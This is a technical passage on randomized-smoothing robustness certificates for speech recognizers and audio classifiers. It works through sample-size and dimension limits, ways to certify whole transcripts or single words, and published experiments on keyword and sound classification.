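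The cap on the certified radius R rises slowly with the number of runs because a normal distribution has thin tails, so each increase in R requires ruling out a much rarer event. Certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 runs that all agree (Cohen and colleagues give a round figure of 100,000), and 5σ takes about 24 million.

The effect is visible in their ImageNet results. At σ = 0.5 and n = 100,000 the cap is 1.90, and certified accuracy falls from 29% at radius 1.5 to zero at radius 2.0. (A summary table in the paper credits σ = 0.5 with 19% at radius 2.0, but the detailed results give that figure for σ = 1.0, and the cap confirms that it can't belong to σ = 0.5.)

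The number of runs also limits the certified radius in audio classification. In *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) certified classifiers of spoken keywords and environmental sounds with 10,000 runs per clip. At σ = 0.01, the median certified radius was 0.031986 for both tasks, which matches the limit for 10,000 runs to the last digit. At least half of the radii included in that median were therefore at the limit, and only more runs could have shown whether larger radii could be certified.

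When the base model agrees with itself less often, extra runs soon stop helping. At 99% agreement, going from 10,000 runs to 100,000 raises the radius only from 2.21σ to 2.29σ. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, made this precise with an approximation,

R ≈ σ Φ⁻¹(p − z √(p(1 − p)/n)),

where z is 3.09 for α = 0.001. The subtracted term is about three standard errors of the estimated probability, and it shrinks with the square root of n. They found that using 10 to 100 times fewer runs commonly costs only about 20% of the radius, and they suggest using the formula to decide when to stop sampling. The group's later paper, *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), extends the analysis to models that process both images and text.

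Using fewer runs shrinks the certified radius most for the inputs on which the base model is most consistent. Cutting 100,000 runs to 1,000 reduces the radius by 14% when 99% of runs agree, but by 35% when all of them do. For speech, the loss comes from a radius that is already tiny compared with the recording.

Sampling still takes so much computation that researchers are trying to replace it. *RRISE* (2026) puts the compute needed to certify 50,000 ImageNet photographs with 100,000 runs each at more than 1,500 GPU-hours, and trains a second network to predict the smoothed probabilities instead. A one-time conformal calibration on sample data then converts the predictions into radii. This type of calibration normally controls the error rate only on average, over inputs like those in the calibration set, whereas Clopper–Pearson controls it for each recording separately.

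### The limit set by dimension

The formula for R doesn't contain d, the number of samples in the recording, but the norm of the noise grows with d. Each squared noise value averages σ², and there are d of them, so the norm is close to σ√d. For ten seconds of audio, d is 160,000 and the norm is 400σ, give or take about 0.7σ.

With 10,000 agreeing runs, the certified radius is 3.2σ. The base model therefore has to keep its answer under noise 125 times larger, or 42 dB louder, than the largest perturbation the certificate covers. The certificate is still worth having because the noise is typically only σ along the direction an attacker chooses, so a shift of 3.2σ is large by comparison.

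The 42 dB gives a simple conversion for ten-second recordings: the best certified signal-to-noise ratio is the SNR of the smoothing noise plus 42 dB. Take a recording with a root-mean-square sample size of 0.06, an assumed but ordinary level, and smooth it at σ = 0.01. The recording's norm is 0.06 × 400 = 24 and the noise's norm is 4, so the noise is at 15.6 dB. The certified radius is 0.032, and the certified SNR is

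20 log₁₀(24 / 0.032) ≈ 57.5 dB.

A perturbation of that size changes a typical sample by 2.6 steps on the 16-bit scale, about nine times the rounding error from saving the file at 16 bits.

To cover every inaudible perturbation, a certificate would have to include those about 25 dB below the speech, which requires smoothing noise at −17 dB, seven times the norm of the speech. Even noise at 0 dB, which Whisper already handled badly, would certify only perturbations at least 42 dB below the speech. Using 100,000 runs instead of 10,000 improves these figures by 1.5 dB.

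Longer recordings widen the gap between noise and certificate, from 32 dB for one second of audio to 42 dB for ten seconds and 48 dB for forty. Cohen and colleagues addressed a similar concern about images by noting that a high-resolution photograph tolerates more noise per pixel, because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. The audio equivalent of resolution is the sampling rate. Doubling it spreads the noise over twice the range of frequencies, so a recognizer that uses only the speech frequencies can tolerate a σ about 1.4 times as large. But the recording's norm grows by the same factor, so the certified SNR doesn't change. Extra duration doesn't even raise the tolerable σ when the added samples contain new words instead of repeating the old ones.

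The base model's tolerance for noise depends heavily on its training. Olivier and Raj found that without special training, DeepSpeech2's WER rose from 9.7% on clean speech to 27% with noise at σ = 0.01 and 63% at σ = 0.02. After they fine-tuned it on noisy speech, the WER at those noise levels was 11% and 16%. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) likewise reports that certified accuracy drops sharply for image classifiers trained only on clean data. The theorem covers any model, but a useful certificate usually requires retraining.

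Noise lowers accuracy even when the classifier is retrained for it. Cohen and colleagues trained a separate ImageNet classifier for each noise level, and accuracy without an attack was 67% at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1.0. More noise allows larger certified radii but leaves fewer correct labels to certify.

### Between the certificate and the attack

Olivier and Raj's targeted attack broke their trained defense at σ = 0.01 with a perturbation at 14 dB. The table shows what this and the other perturbation sizes correspond to in the example recording.

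| Signal added to the recording | SNR | Norm | Typical change to one sample, in 16-bit steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted attack | 14 dB | 4.8 | 390 |
| Smoothing noise, σ = 0.01 | 15.6 dB | 4.0 | 330 |
| Untargeted attack | 35 dB | 0.43 | 35 |
| Largest certificate, 10,000 runs | 57.5 dB | 0.032 | 2.6 |
| Largest certificate, 16 runs | 76 dB | 0.0038 | 0.31 |
| Rounding to 16 bits | 77 dB | 0.0035 | 0.29 |

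The targeted attack is 150 times (43.5 dB) larger than the largest perturbation that 10,000 runs can certify. The smallest perturbation that produces the attacker's sentence could lie anywhere between the two.

The two ends of the range also involve different voting rules. The certificate applies to a model that returns the most probable whole output, and it assumes that all 10,000 runs agree. The attacked recognizer used ROVER voting over 16 transcripts, which the theorem does not cover. A majority vote over those 16 runs could at best certify a perturbation barely larger than the file's rounding error. The comparison shows roughly how large the gap is, but it does not give lower and upper bounds on any one system's robustness.

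The range is narrower if any change to the transcript counts as a success for the attacker. The untargeted attack at 35 dB, the smallest one tried, changed some of the trained defense's transcripts. Its perturbation was still 13 times the largest possible certified radius, a gap of 22.5 dB.

### What other kinds of noise could do

Many attacks on speech limit the L∞ norm, the largest change to any single sample, rather than the L2 norm. An L2 certificate gives some protection against them. If no sample changes by more than c, the perturbation's L2 norm is at most c√d, so a radius R covers every perturbation with c below R/√d. In the example, this limit is 0.00008, or 2.6 steps. Tramèr and colleagues needed a median change of 41 steps to fool an undefended recognizer. Certifying against changes that large with 10,000 runs would require smoothing noise with a σ of 0.16, more than twice the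 size of a typical sample of the speech.

Gaussian noise suits the L2 norm, but several papers from early 2020 found little room for another noise to suit L∞ better. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) covers any noise drawn independently for each sample from the same symmetric distribution. Its argument uses a base model whose label depends only on the sum of all d samples. The noise changes this sum by about σ√d, because positive and negative values largely cancel. An attacker who adds the same small amount ε to every sample changes it by εd. An ε of roughly σ/√d is then enough to flip the label, so no certificate based on the label probabilities alone can cover much more than that.

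Under their bounds, if σ = 0.01 and all 10,000 runs agree, no noise of this kind can certify more than about 22 steps per sample on a ten-second recording. For the family that includes Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise, the limit is about 9 steps, and Gaussian noise achieves 2.6. Another distribution might therefore improve on Gaussian noise by a small factor, but none can remove the division by √d.

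Some noise distributions give much weaker guarantees. Kumar and colleagues showed that if the noise in each sample is uniform between two limits, the certified L2 radius is below 3.5σ/√d, however consistent the base model is. For ten seconds of audio, that bound is 0.009σ, less than 1/300 of the Gaussian figure.

*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming independence. For a fixed L∞ radius, the noise variance has to grow in proportion to d in at least 99% of the audio samples. As d grows, the noise must eventually drown out any signal with a fixed range of values, such as digital audio.

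The most general result, from *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020), allows the noise to follow any distribution, even a different one for each input. Its only condition is that for any two inputs at least one unit apart, some base model can still tell their noisy copies apart. Under that condition, the certifiable L∞ radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the input dimension, and the L2 radius can't exceed a constant. Gaussian noise achieves the best possible dependence on d in both cases.

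The L∞ part shows that a certificate using only p can't cover a fixed change per sample for recordings of every length. The L2 part is a loose limit for speech, because it caps the radius at some multiple of the distance at which two recordings must remain distinguishable, and in the example two unrelated sentences are about a thousand times further apart than the certified radius. The certificate stops at 57.5 dB because recognizers can't tolerate much more noise, though better models could.

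The certified radius is also limited relative to the size of the noise. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites a 2021 bound by Wu and colleagues that covers every continuous noise distribution symmetric about zero. Under this bound, the L2 radius can be at most 5/√d times a norm that the noise stays within with probability about p. For ten seconds of audio, 5/√d is 1/80, so the Gaussian ratio of 1/125 is within a factor of 1.6, or 4 dB, of this limit. The bound no longer applies when p exceeds 0.9999995, but confirming such a value at α = 0.001 takes about 14 million runs that all agree.

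All these certificates use only the base model's label probabilities under a single noise distribution. Yang and colleagues noted that collecting more information could get around their result, though the method they cite was 100 times slower than ordinary smoothing. In *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) later tried a faster version that also measures how often the base model is right under a second distribution with smaller noise. If the base model is always right when the norm of the noise is below a certain threshold, and d is large enough, they can certify a radius of at least 0.02σ√d, which grows with the length of the recording.

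For ten seconds of audio, the radius would be 8σ, and the example's certificate would improve from 57.5 dB to 49.5 dB. But this assumes the model is always right, which no finite number of runs can confirm. When Li and colleagues replaced that assumption with one that sampling can establish, the growth with d quickly faded, although their radii on image classifiers remained larger than the standard ones.

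## Extending the proof from labels to transcripts

The classifier theorem holds for any number of labels, so it applies to a speech recognizer if every possible sentence is treated as a separate label. If the base model outputs the same sentence with probability above 1/2 on noisy copies of a recording, the theorem gives a certified radius for that sentence.

In practice, no transcript has a probability close to 1/2. Olivier and Raj found that 100 noisy copies of a recording typically gave 100 different transcripts. A transcript with a probability of 5% would appear at least twice in 100 runs about 96% of the time, so even the most likely transcript of such a recording probably has a probability below 5%. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* calls smoothing that treats each distinct sentence as its own label "essentially useless" for models that generate text.

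Exact transcripts are hard to certify in large part because of their length. Suppose noise leaves each word of a 20-word sentence intact with probability 0.95, independently of the other words. The exact sentence then appears in only 36% of runs (0.95 to the power 20), so the standard procedure has to abstain. If each word stays intact with probability 0.99, the exact sentence appears in 82% of runs and has a certified radius of up to 0.91σ. But an 80-word passage would then be exactly right in only 45% of runs, and the procedure would again abstain. These figures are somewhat pessimistic because real errors cluster, so more sentences are error-free at the same average error rate.

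Image segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel, has the same problem. In *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021), Fischer, Baader and Vechev simulated an output with 100 parts, one of which went wrong five times as often as the rest. When they treated the whole output as one label, certification failed almost as soon as the error rate rose above zero. With error rates of 1% for the ordinary parts and 5% for the bad one, all 100 parts are right only 35% of the time.

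Only the standard procedure requires the top sentence's probability to exceed 1/2. The formula that also uses the runner-up's probability gives a positive radius whenever one sentence is more likely than any other. In the 36% example, the strongest rival might be the same sentence with one specific word misheard in one specific way. Its probability would be at most 1.9%, which gives a radius of 0.86σ. But the formula is little help for recordings like Olivier and Raj's, because 100 runs that all produce different transcripts don't show which sentence is most likely.

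### Counting near misses

Olivier and Raj's solution is to accept transcripts that are nearly right. Fix a sentence s and an output tolerance k, and define a function h that takes a noisy recording z:

h(z) = 1 if WER(f(z), s) ≤ k, and 0 otherwise.

This is a classifier with two labels, so the theorem applies to it without any new mathematics. If h returns 1 with probability at least p on noisy copies of x, and p is above 1/2, then

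P[WER(f(x + δ + noise), s) ≤ k] > 1/2 for every δ with ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p).

To compute the certificate, one first chooses s, for instance by transcribing the clean recording, and then counts the acceptable transcripts of fresh noisy copies. If 9,200 of 10,000 transcripts are within k of s, the lower confidence bound on p is about 0.911 and the certified radius R is about 1.35σ. For the ten-second recording in the earlier example, with σ = 0.01, a perturbation of that size has an SNR of 65 dB, compared with 57.5 dB for the best possible result with 10,000 runs.

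In the example with 20 words and 95% survival, a tolerance of 10% would give a count of roughly 9,200. The table includes only substitutions and deletions, and its radii assume the probabilities are known exactly.

| Word errors allowed in 20 words | k | Acceptable runs if each word survives 95% of the time | Radius | Acceptable runs at 99% | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 36% | none | 82% | 0.91σ |
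| 1 | 5% | 74% | 0.63σ | 98.3% | 2.12σ |
| 2 | 10% | 92.5% | 1.44σ | 99.90% | 3.09σ |
| 3 | 15% | 98.4% | 2.15σ | 99.996% | 3.93σ |

A percentage tolerance also reverses the effect of length if the tolerance is above the average error rate under noise. With an average error rate of 5% and a tolerance of 10%, the share of acceptable runs rises from 92.5% for 20 words to 95% for 40, because the error rate of a longer transcript stays closer to the average. If the tolerance is below the average error rate, the share falls as recordings get longer. Sentences of nine words or fewer don't benefit from a 10% tolerance, because a single wrong word exceeds it.

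The theorem requires the noise to be added where the perturbation is measured. As Park and colleagues point out, adding noise to the waveform gives a different guarantee from adding it to features computed from the waveform. The noise distribution also can't depend on the recording. *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) describes a defense for spoken dialogue models that adjusts the noise to each frame of speech during training. If the noise adapts to the speech, a perturbation could change the noise as well as the signal, which would invalidate the proof, so the certified version keeps the noise distribution fixed.

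Even when the conditions hold, the guarantee is only that the transcript from a single noisy run is within k of s with probability above one half. The guaranteed probability is barely above one half at the edge of the certified radius and at least 75% at half the radius.

The remaining transcripts can be arbitrarily bad. If WER is capped at 100%, then with k = 10% the average WER from s can reach 55% at the edge of the radius and 32.5% halfway there. Without that cap, the guarantee does not limit the average. *Too Good to Be True* (2026), a study of using speech recognizers to evaluate noise-removal software, reports that repeated phrases drove Whisper's word accuracy as low as −2,061%, or a WER of 2,161%.

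### From one noisy transcript to the system's output

Olivier and Raj's recognizer uses a ROVER vote to combine transcripts of noisy copies of the audio into the one that users receive. They chose ROVER after comparing several ways of combining the transcripts. It adds the transcripts to an alignment one at a time, then votes on the word at each position, where "no word" can also win.

The WER guarantee doesn't carry over to the transcript that vote produces. For example, there might be five noisy transcripts of a 20-word sentence, with a tolerance of one wrong word. Two contain the attacker's sentence, which is also 20 words long and differs from the correct one at every position. The other three each have one wrong word, each at a different position, and each matches the attacker's word there. The attacker's word wins by three votes to two at each of those positions, so the combined transcript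 has three errors, although most of the transcripts have only one. This example is contrived, and ROVER usually helps, but a proof has to cover contrived cases too.

*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) changes the voting rule so that a proof does cover the output. The method treats outputs as points separated by some distance and returns the center of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy outputs. For transcripts, the center is the sentence that is within the fewest edits of at least half of the noisy transcripts.

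The proof is short. Let c be the center for the clean recording. Suppose that, for every allowed perturbation, more than half of the noisy outputs still lie within a distance ρ of c. Let c′ be the center for the perturbed recording:

1. The ball around c′ is the smallest that holds at least half of the perturbed recording's noisy outputs. The ball around c also holds half of them, so the radius of the ball around c′ is at most ρ.
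2. One ball holds at least half of the outputs and the other holds more than half, so at least one output y lies in both.
3. Since y is within ρ of both centers, d(c, c′) ≤ d(c, y) + d(y, c′) ≤ 2ρ.

ρ follows from the classifier proof, which limits how far a perturbation of norm ε can lower the share of outputs inside a fixed ball. To keep that share above one half, the ball must contain more than a share Φ(ε/σ) of the clean recording's noisy outputs, which is 84% when ε = σ and 97.7% when ε = 2σ. In practice, Kumar and Goldstein raise these shares to about 87% and 98.5% to allow for sampling error. Finding the exact center can take too much computing, so they use the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the others. The ball around this output can have up to twice the radius of the best one, which raises the limit from 2ρ to 3ρ.

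In the example with 20 words and 95% survival, 92.5% of the noisy transcripts are within two edits of the undamaged sentence. If that sentence is the center, ρ is 2 at ε = σ, and no perturbation of that size can move the output by more than six edits. At ε = 2σ, ρ is 4 and the limit is 12 edits for a 20-word sentence, which is too loose to be very useful. The WER threshold gave a limit of two errors at radii up to 1.44σ, but that limit applied only to a single noisy run and was only guaranteed to hold with probability above one half. Covering the actual output triples the limit, from two errors to six at ε = σ.

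Center smoothing also takes a lot of computing. Kumar and Goldstein's default is 10,000 runs to find the center, another 10,000 to check it and a million to compute the certificate. Comparing every pair among 10,000 transcripts would add about 50 million edit-distance calculations. Kumar and Goldstein tested the method on images, not speech. With a face detector, they could guarantee at least 80% overlap between the boxes around a face before and after a perturbation of norm 2σ. Olivier and Raj left the use of center smoothing for speech an open question.

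For transcripts, the proof requires a distance that is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. The minimum number of word edits between two sentences has both properties. It is symmetric because each deletion in one direction is an insertion in the other, and it satisfies the triangle inequality because editing a into b and then b into c is one way to edit a into c.

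WER is not symmetric and does not satisfy the triangle inequality, because it divides by the length of the reference. Suppose three texts have 100, 10 and 1 words, and each shorter text is the beginning of the longer ones. The 100-word text has a WER of 9,900% when the one-word text is the reference, but the one-word text has a WER of only 99% when the 100-word text is the reference. The WER is 900% for the 10-word text measured against the one-word text, and also 900% for the 100-word text measured against the 10-word text. These add up to 1,800%, far less than the 9,900% between the 100-word text and the one-word reference.

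Kumar and Goldstein suggest fixes for distances that are not metrics, but these don't work for WER. Taking the larger of the WERs in the two directions makes it symmetric, but the same three texts still violate the triangle inequality. The proof also holds when the inequality is violated by at most a constant factor, though the resulting limit is looser. Here the factor is 5.5, and it grows without bound for longer texts. It is better to certify the number of edits and divide by the length of the clean output at the end.

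### Bounding a number

Some uses of a recognizer depend on a number, such as a confidence score or the time a word ends. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) developed median smoothing for object detectors, whose output includes the coordinates of boxes. The smoothed model returns the median of the number over noisy copies of the input. If the perturbation has norm less than ε, the new median lies between the Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ) percentiles of the values for noisy copies of the clean input. For ε = σ, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles.

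The proof again turns the output into a yes-or-no classifier, here for whether the number is below some value t. If more than 84% of the clean recording's noisy copies give a number below t, more than half of the perturbed recording's noisy copies do too, so its median can't be above t.

Smoothing with the mean gives weaker limits because the proof must account for the most extreme value the averaged quantity could take. Suppose the average WER under noise is 5%. If WER can't exceed 100%, a perturbation of norm σ can raise the average to at most 26%. If WER can reach Whisper's 2,161%, the limit is 72%. The median needs no cap on WER because a few very large values hardly change it.

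Olivier and Raj's method fixes k and finds the largest perturbation for which the median WER from a fixed sentence stays within k. Median smoothing, applied to the same WER, fixes the perturbation size and finds k. In the 20-word example, the median error count is at most two for ε = σ and three for ε = 2σ. The guarantee still applies to the typical noisy transcript, not the text a user receives, so median smoothing is most useful for outputs that are themselves numbers.

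Chiang and colleagues also put a denoiser in front of the detector to tighten the certificate. They could do this because the theorem treats the whole pipeline as the base model. For speech, a denoiser that made noisy transcripts agree more often would likewise increase the certified radius without retraining the recognizer.

### Certificates for single words

A limit on the total number of errors doesn't show which words are safe. Fischer and colleagues certify each pixel of a segmented image separately, and their method is the natural template for certifying single words. They choose a threshold τ of at least 1/2. If a pixel's most likely label has a probability above τ, the model keeps that label, and otherwise it abstains on that pixel. No perturbation with norm up to σΦ⁻¹(τ) can change any of the labels kept. If one pixel is unstable, only that pixel goes uncertified.

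If each of N pixel tests has a chance α of wrongly issuing a certificate, the chance of at least one false certificate can be as high as Nα. The Bonferroni correction runs every test at level α/N instead. The Holm correction ranks the tests from the strongest evidence to the weakest, then requires the strongest to pass at level α/N, the next at α/(N − 1), and so on until one fails. Both keep the chance of any false certificate at α or below, but Holm results in fewer abstentions.

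This worked well for Fischer and colleagues on street scenes with about two million pixels each. With 100 runs per image, τ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, the certified model labeled 88% of pixels correctly and abstained on 11%, while the base model labeled 91% correctly.

A sentence has far fewer parts than an image, so the correction reduces the radius only slightly. If each of 20 words appears in 9,500 of 10,000 noisy transcripts, then with α = 0.001/20 for each word, the lower bound is 0.941 and the radius is about 1.56σ. With 99.9% confidence, this radius holds for all 20 words at once, even though the exact sentence appears in only 36% of runs. This is possible because voting on words requires each word to be right in most runs, but doesn't require all 20 to be right in the same run, as voting on whole sentences does.

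The difficulty is matching words across transcripts. Every pixel has a fixed position, but one extra word shifts all the words after it. If "please send the signed contract" and "please do send the signed contract" are compared position by position, only the first word matches. Chiang and colleagues faced a similar problem with object detectors, which return lists of boxes whose length and order vary from run to run. They sorted the boxes and divided them into bins, so that missing a dog in one run wouldn't affect the comparison of cars.

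Aligning the transcripts makes it possible to vote on individual words, but the theorem requires each vote to depend on only one noisy copy. ROVER doesn't satisfy this, because the position of a transcript's words in the vote depends on the other transcripts and the order in which ROVER merges them. Aligning each transcript separately with a fixed sentence s, under a fixed rule for ties, meets the requirement. For example, whether the third word of s appears in its place is then a yes-or-no property of a single noisy copy.

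But s comes from the clean recording, which a system under attack never receives. The system would have to align its transcripts with a sentence derived from the perturbed recording. The certificate therefore guarantees that each certified word keeps its place relative to s in more than half of the noisy transcripts, but not that the word appears in the system's final output.

Certifying the words of s also does not rule out insertions. An attacker could leave "do" and "send" intact and put "not" between them. Ruling out insertions requires a test for each gap as well as each word, or 41 tests for a 20-word sentence. *What Was That Again?* (Cullen, Marchant and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tests both for the presence of words and for the exclusion of others.

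Recognizers that label every frame, such as DeepSpeech, can avoid alignment because frames have fixed positions, as pixels do. However, certifying all 500 frames of a ten-second recording is stricter than necessary, because moving a letter by one frame usually leaves the text the same even though it changes two labels. Abstentions can also make the text ambiguous. If the model abstains on the only frame between two l's, the result could be "l" or "ll".

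Decoders that write one token at a time have a further problem, since each choice depends on the text so far. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, study this problem under a different threat, an attacker who tampers with a language model's training data. They split the data into separate parts, train a model on each and take a vote among the models. A tampered example can corrupt only one model, so a large enough lead in the vote guarantees the winning token. But the certificate for the tenth token assumes that the first nine are unchanged, so if an attacker can change the second token, the certificates for all later tokens no longer apply.

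The proof extends to a sequence if all the models vote on each token before any of them continues, and the sequence gets only the smallest certificate among its tokens. If the first token can't change, every model continues from the same text, so the second token's certificate applies, and so on for the rest of the sequence. This is slower because every model has to wait for the others at every token.

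Voting on whole phrases needs fewer pauses, but the votes scatter as the phrases get longer. When the phrase is the full transcript, the problem is the same as when 100 noisy copies produce 100 different transcripts. Even token-by-token voting gave only short guarantees. With 20 versions of one small model, standard voting certified an average of 6.1 tokens against one tampered training example, 2.8 against three and 0.5 against nine. Adding a run-off between the leading tokens raised the average to 8.1 against one tampered example and 0.8 against nine.

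The same reasoning would work for a smoothed speech decoder, with noisy copies of the recording in place of separately trained models. Decoding for every copy would continue from the text agreed so far, so all the votes would be on the same position and no alignment would be necessary. Because the end of the sentence is itself a token, the certificate would cover insertions too. It would also apply to the sentence that the system returns. However, the system would have to synchronize thousands of decoders, and many of them would be continuing from text that they would not have produced on their own.

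### What a tolerance lets through

The fixed sentence s is normally the recognizer's own transcript, which may differ from what the speaker said. A recognizer that always writes "sign" for "signed" could get an excellent certificate for the wrong word. On a test set with human transcripts, researchers can use the correct transcript as s, so that the certificate limits the error directly. In everyday use nobody has the correct transcript, but the triangle inequality for edits still gives a limit. If s has one error in 20 words and k allows two more edits, an acceptable noisy transcript has at most three errors, or 15%. However, the number of errors in s for a particular recording can only be estimated from the recognizer's accuracy on similar speech.

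The tolerance also doesn't measure changes in meaning. At k = 10%, omitting "not" from an 11-word instruction is within the tolerance, but replacing "do not" with "don't" exceeds it because that takes two edits, even though the meaning stays the same.

The count also depends on the scoring rule. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) reports both ordinary WER and a stricter version that counts wrong capitals and missing commas as errors. Under the stricter version, fewer noisy transcripts would fall within the same k, so the certified radius would shrink without any change in the recognizer.

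An alternative is to group transcripts by meaning or consequence before counting them. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* does this for models that answer questions about images. A second model, the oracle, sorts answers into harmful and harmless, matches them to a robot's list of commands, or merges answers with the same meaning. A voice assistant could similarly group transcripts by the action they trigger. The recognizer and oracle together then form an ordinary classifier, and the theorem guarantees the class the oracle assigns.

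Guaranteeing the true meaning is harder, because the oracle makes mistakes. Suppose it errs at a rate e below 1/2, and q is the probability that it judges an answer to have the winning meaning. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* derives the true probability as

p = (q − e) / (1 − 2e).

When q is above 1/2, p is at least q, so the paper concludes that q is a safe lower bound on p even if e is unknown.

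But that derivation assumes that the oracle is equally likely to err in both directions. Suppose it instead accepts every right answer and a fifth of the wrong ones. If 45% of answers are right, it accepts 56% of them all, so the procedure certifies that most answers are right when most are wrong, even though the oracle's overall error rate is only 11%. A language model that tends to overlook a missing "not" would make this kind of one-sided error.

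When the danger is one particular output, it's easier to certify that the attacker can't produce it. Let h return 1 if the transcript is "OK Google, browse to evil.com". If none of 10,000 noisy transcripts match, the probability of a match is at most 0.00069, and no perturbation smaller than 3.20σ can raise it to one half. The transcript doesn't otherwise have to be stable. This is the largest radius that 10,000 runs can give. Ghitu and Wicker also separate the two goals, calling resistance to any change "stability" and resistance to a specified harmful output "validity". For their small model, the stability guarantee against one tampered example covered 6.1 tokens, and the validity guarantee covered 20.8.

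However, one half is a high limit for the probability that a noisy run outputs an attacker's command. Lowering the limit to 1% reduces the radius from 3.20σ to 0.87σ. The certificate also covers only the outputs specified in advance, so if a system acts on several wordings of a command, h must recognize all of them.

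## Experiments that computed certificates for speech systems

Few research groups have run the full certification procedure on a speech system. Most of those that did certified a choice among a few possible answers, such as which keyword a clip contains, rather than a transcript.

### Keywords and environmental sounds

Park and colleagues ran the standard procedure on two audio classifiers. One sorts one-second clips from Speech Commands, a public collection of spoken keywords, into 12 classes, and the other sorts five-second clips from ESC-50, a collection of environmental sounds, into 50. Both are small convolutional networks trained on audio with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.005. For every test clip, the procedure used 100 noisy copies to choose a label and 10,000 more to certify it, with a 0.001 chance of error. The accuracy columns below give the share of clips with the right label and a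 certified radius above zero.

| σ | Accuracy, keywords | Accuracy, environmental sounds | Median radius, both tasks | Median SNR, keywords | Median SNR, environmental sounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 92.25% | 68.70% | 0.007996 | 84.0 dB | 91.0 dB |
| 0.005 | 92.55% | 68.53% | 0.015993 | 78.0 dB | 85.0 dB |
| 0.01 | 92.65% | 68.17% | 0.031986 | 71.9 dB | 78.9 dB |
| 0.02 | 92.10% | 65.53% | 0.063972 | 65.9 dB | 72.9 dB |

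The median radius is 3.199σ at every noise level for both the keyword spotter and the much less accurate sound classifier. This is the largest radius that 10,000 runs can certify at this error rate, so the number of runs limits these medians more than the classifiers do.

The decibel figures contain no more information about the classifiers. Multiplying each radius by the ratio that its SNR stands for gives recording norms of about 126.5 and 282.8, which are the square roots of 16,000 and 80,000. Those are the numbers of samples in one second and five seconds of audio, so the clips must have had a root-mean-square (RMS) level of 1. For a clip of d samples, the median SNR is then

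10 log₁₀ d − 20 log₁₀(3.199σ),

and anyone could have filled in those two columns before training a classifier. The certificates look 7 dB weaker for environmental sounds than for keywords. Park and colleagues attribute this to different waveform energies, and the energies do differ, but only because the clips are five times as long.

The accuracy columns depend on the classifiers, but they count a clip even if its radius is barely above zero, which takes only about 5,155 agreeing runs out of 10,000. Since at least half of the certified clips reached the largest possible radius, the certified accuracy for keywords at 65.9 dB must be between 42% and 92%. The lower figure applies only if every wrongly labeled clip also reached that radius, which is unlikely.

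In a clip with an RMS level of 0.05, a perturbation at 65.9 dB changes a typical sample by only about 0.8 of a 16-bit step. At 84 dB the change is 0.1 of a step, which is less than the error from rounding the file to 16 bits.

The keyword spotter could probably have supported larger certificates. Even at the highest noise level tested, σ = 0.02, the noise was 34 dB quieter than the audio. Keyword accuracy varied by less than 0.6 points over an eightfold range of noise levels, whereas the photograph classifiers of Cohen and colleagues lost 23 points over a fourfold range. The experiment seems to have stopped before noise became a serious problem for the model, so it doesn't show how large a radius the model could support. However, certifying perturbations at 30 dB on one-second clips with 10,000 runs would take a σ of about 1.25, more than 60 times the highest level tested, and the noise would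 be slightly louder than the speech.

### What the radius refers to

Park and colleagues mainly argue that a radius for audio means little unless readers know what the noise was added to. Images usually reach a classifier as a standard grid of pixel values, but audio first goes through several steps, such as resampling, volume adjustment and conversion to frequencies, and researchers can add noise before or after any of them.

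In the simplest case, doubling the volume of a recording doubles its norm, so the same radius corresponds to an SNR 6 dB higher, which is a weaker guarantee. Noise levels from different papers are therefore hard to compare. Noise with σ = 0.01 gives an SNR of 40 dB on clips with an RMS level of 1, but only 15.6 dB on the earlier example recording, which has an RMS level of 0.06. A recognizer that works at 40 dB may fail completely at 15.6 dB.

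Park and colleagues calculated the volume adjustment from the clean clip, which a system under attack never receives. This raises a question about the proof, but the effect here is negligible. A perturbation at 65.9 dB can change the norm of a clip by at most 0.05%, and recalculating the volume from the perturbed clip reduces the certified radius by less than 0.05%. Larger certificates would need a larger correction.

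Park and colleagues tried adding the noise to log-mel features instead of the waveform. Both classifiers begin by computing these features, which are the logarithms of the energy in 64 frequency bands, for a 25-millisecond window that moves forward 10 milliseconds at a time. At σ = 0.02, noise on the features certified 68.42% of environmental sounds, against 65.53% for waveform noise, and 91.59% of keywords, against 92.10%. The higher figure for environmental sounds is not evidence of greater robustness, because the two kinds of certificate cover changes measured in different units. A σ of 0.02 is 2% of a typical sample in the waveform but 0.02 of a logarithmic unit in the features.

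No formula converts one radius into the other, because a small change in one representation can be a large change in the other. Flipping the sign of every sample leaves the log-mel features unchanged, although the perturbation has twice the norm of the recording. Conversely, if a clip has a pause 60 dB below its average level, a waveform perturbation of norm 0.064, the largest the experiment could certify, can raise the energy in one window of that pause about elevenfold. Unless the software sets a floor under the logarithm, the natural logarithm of the energy then rises by 2.4, nearly 40 times the largest feature radius. A feature certificate would not cover that perturbation, even though a waveform certificate with the same numerical radius would.

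#### Clipping

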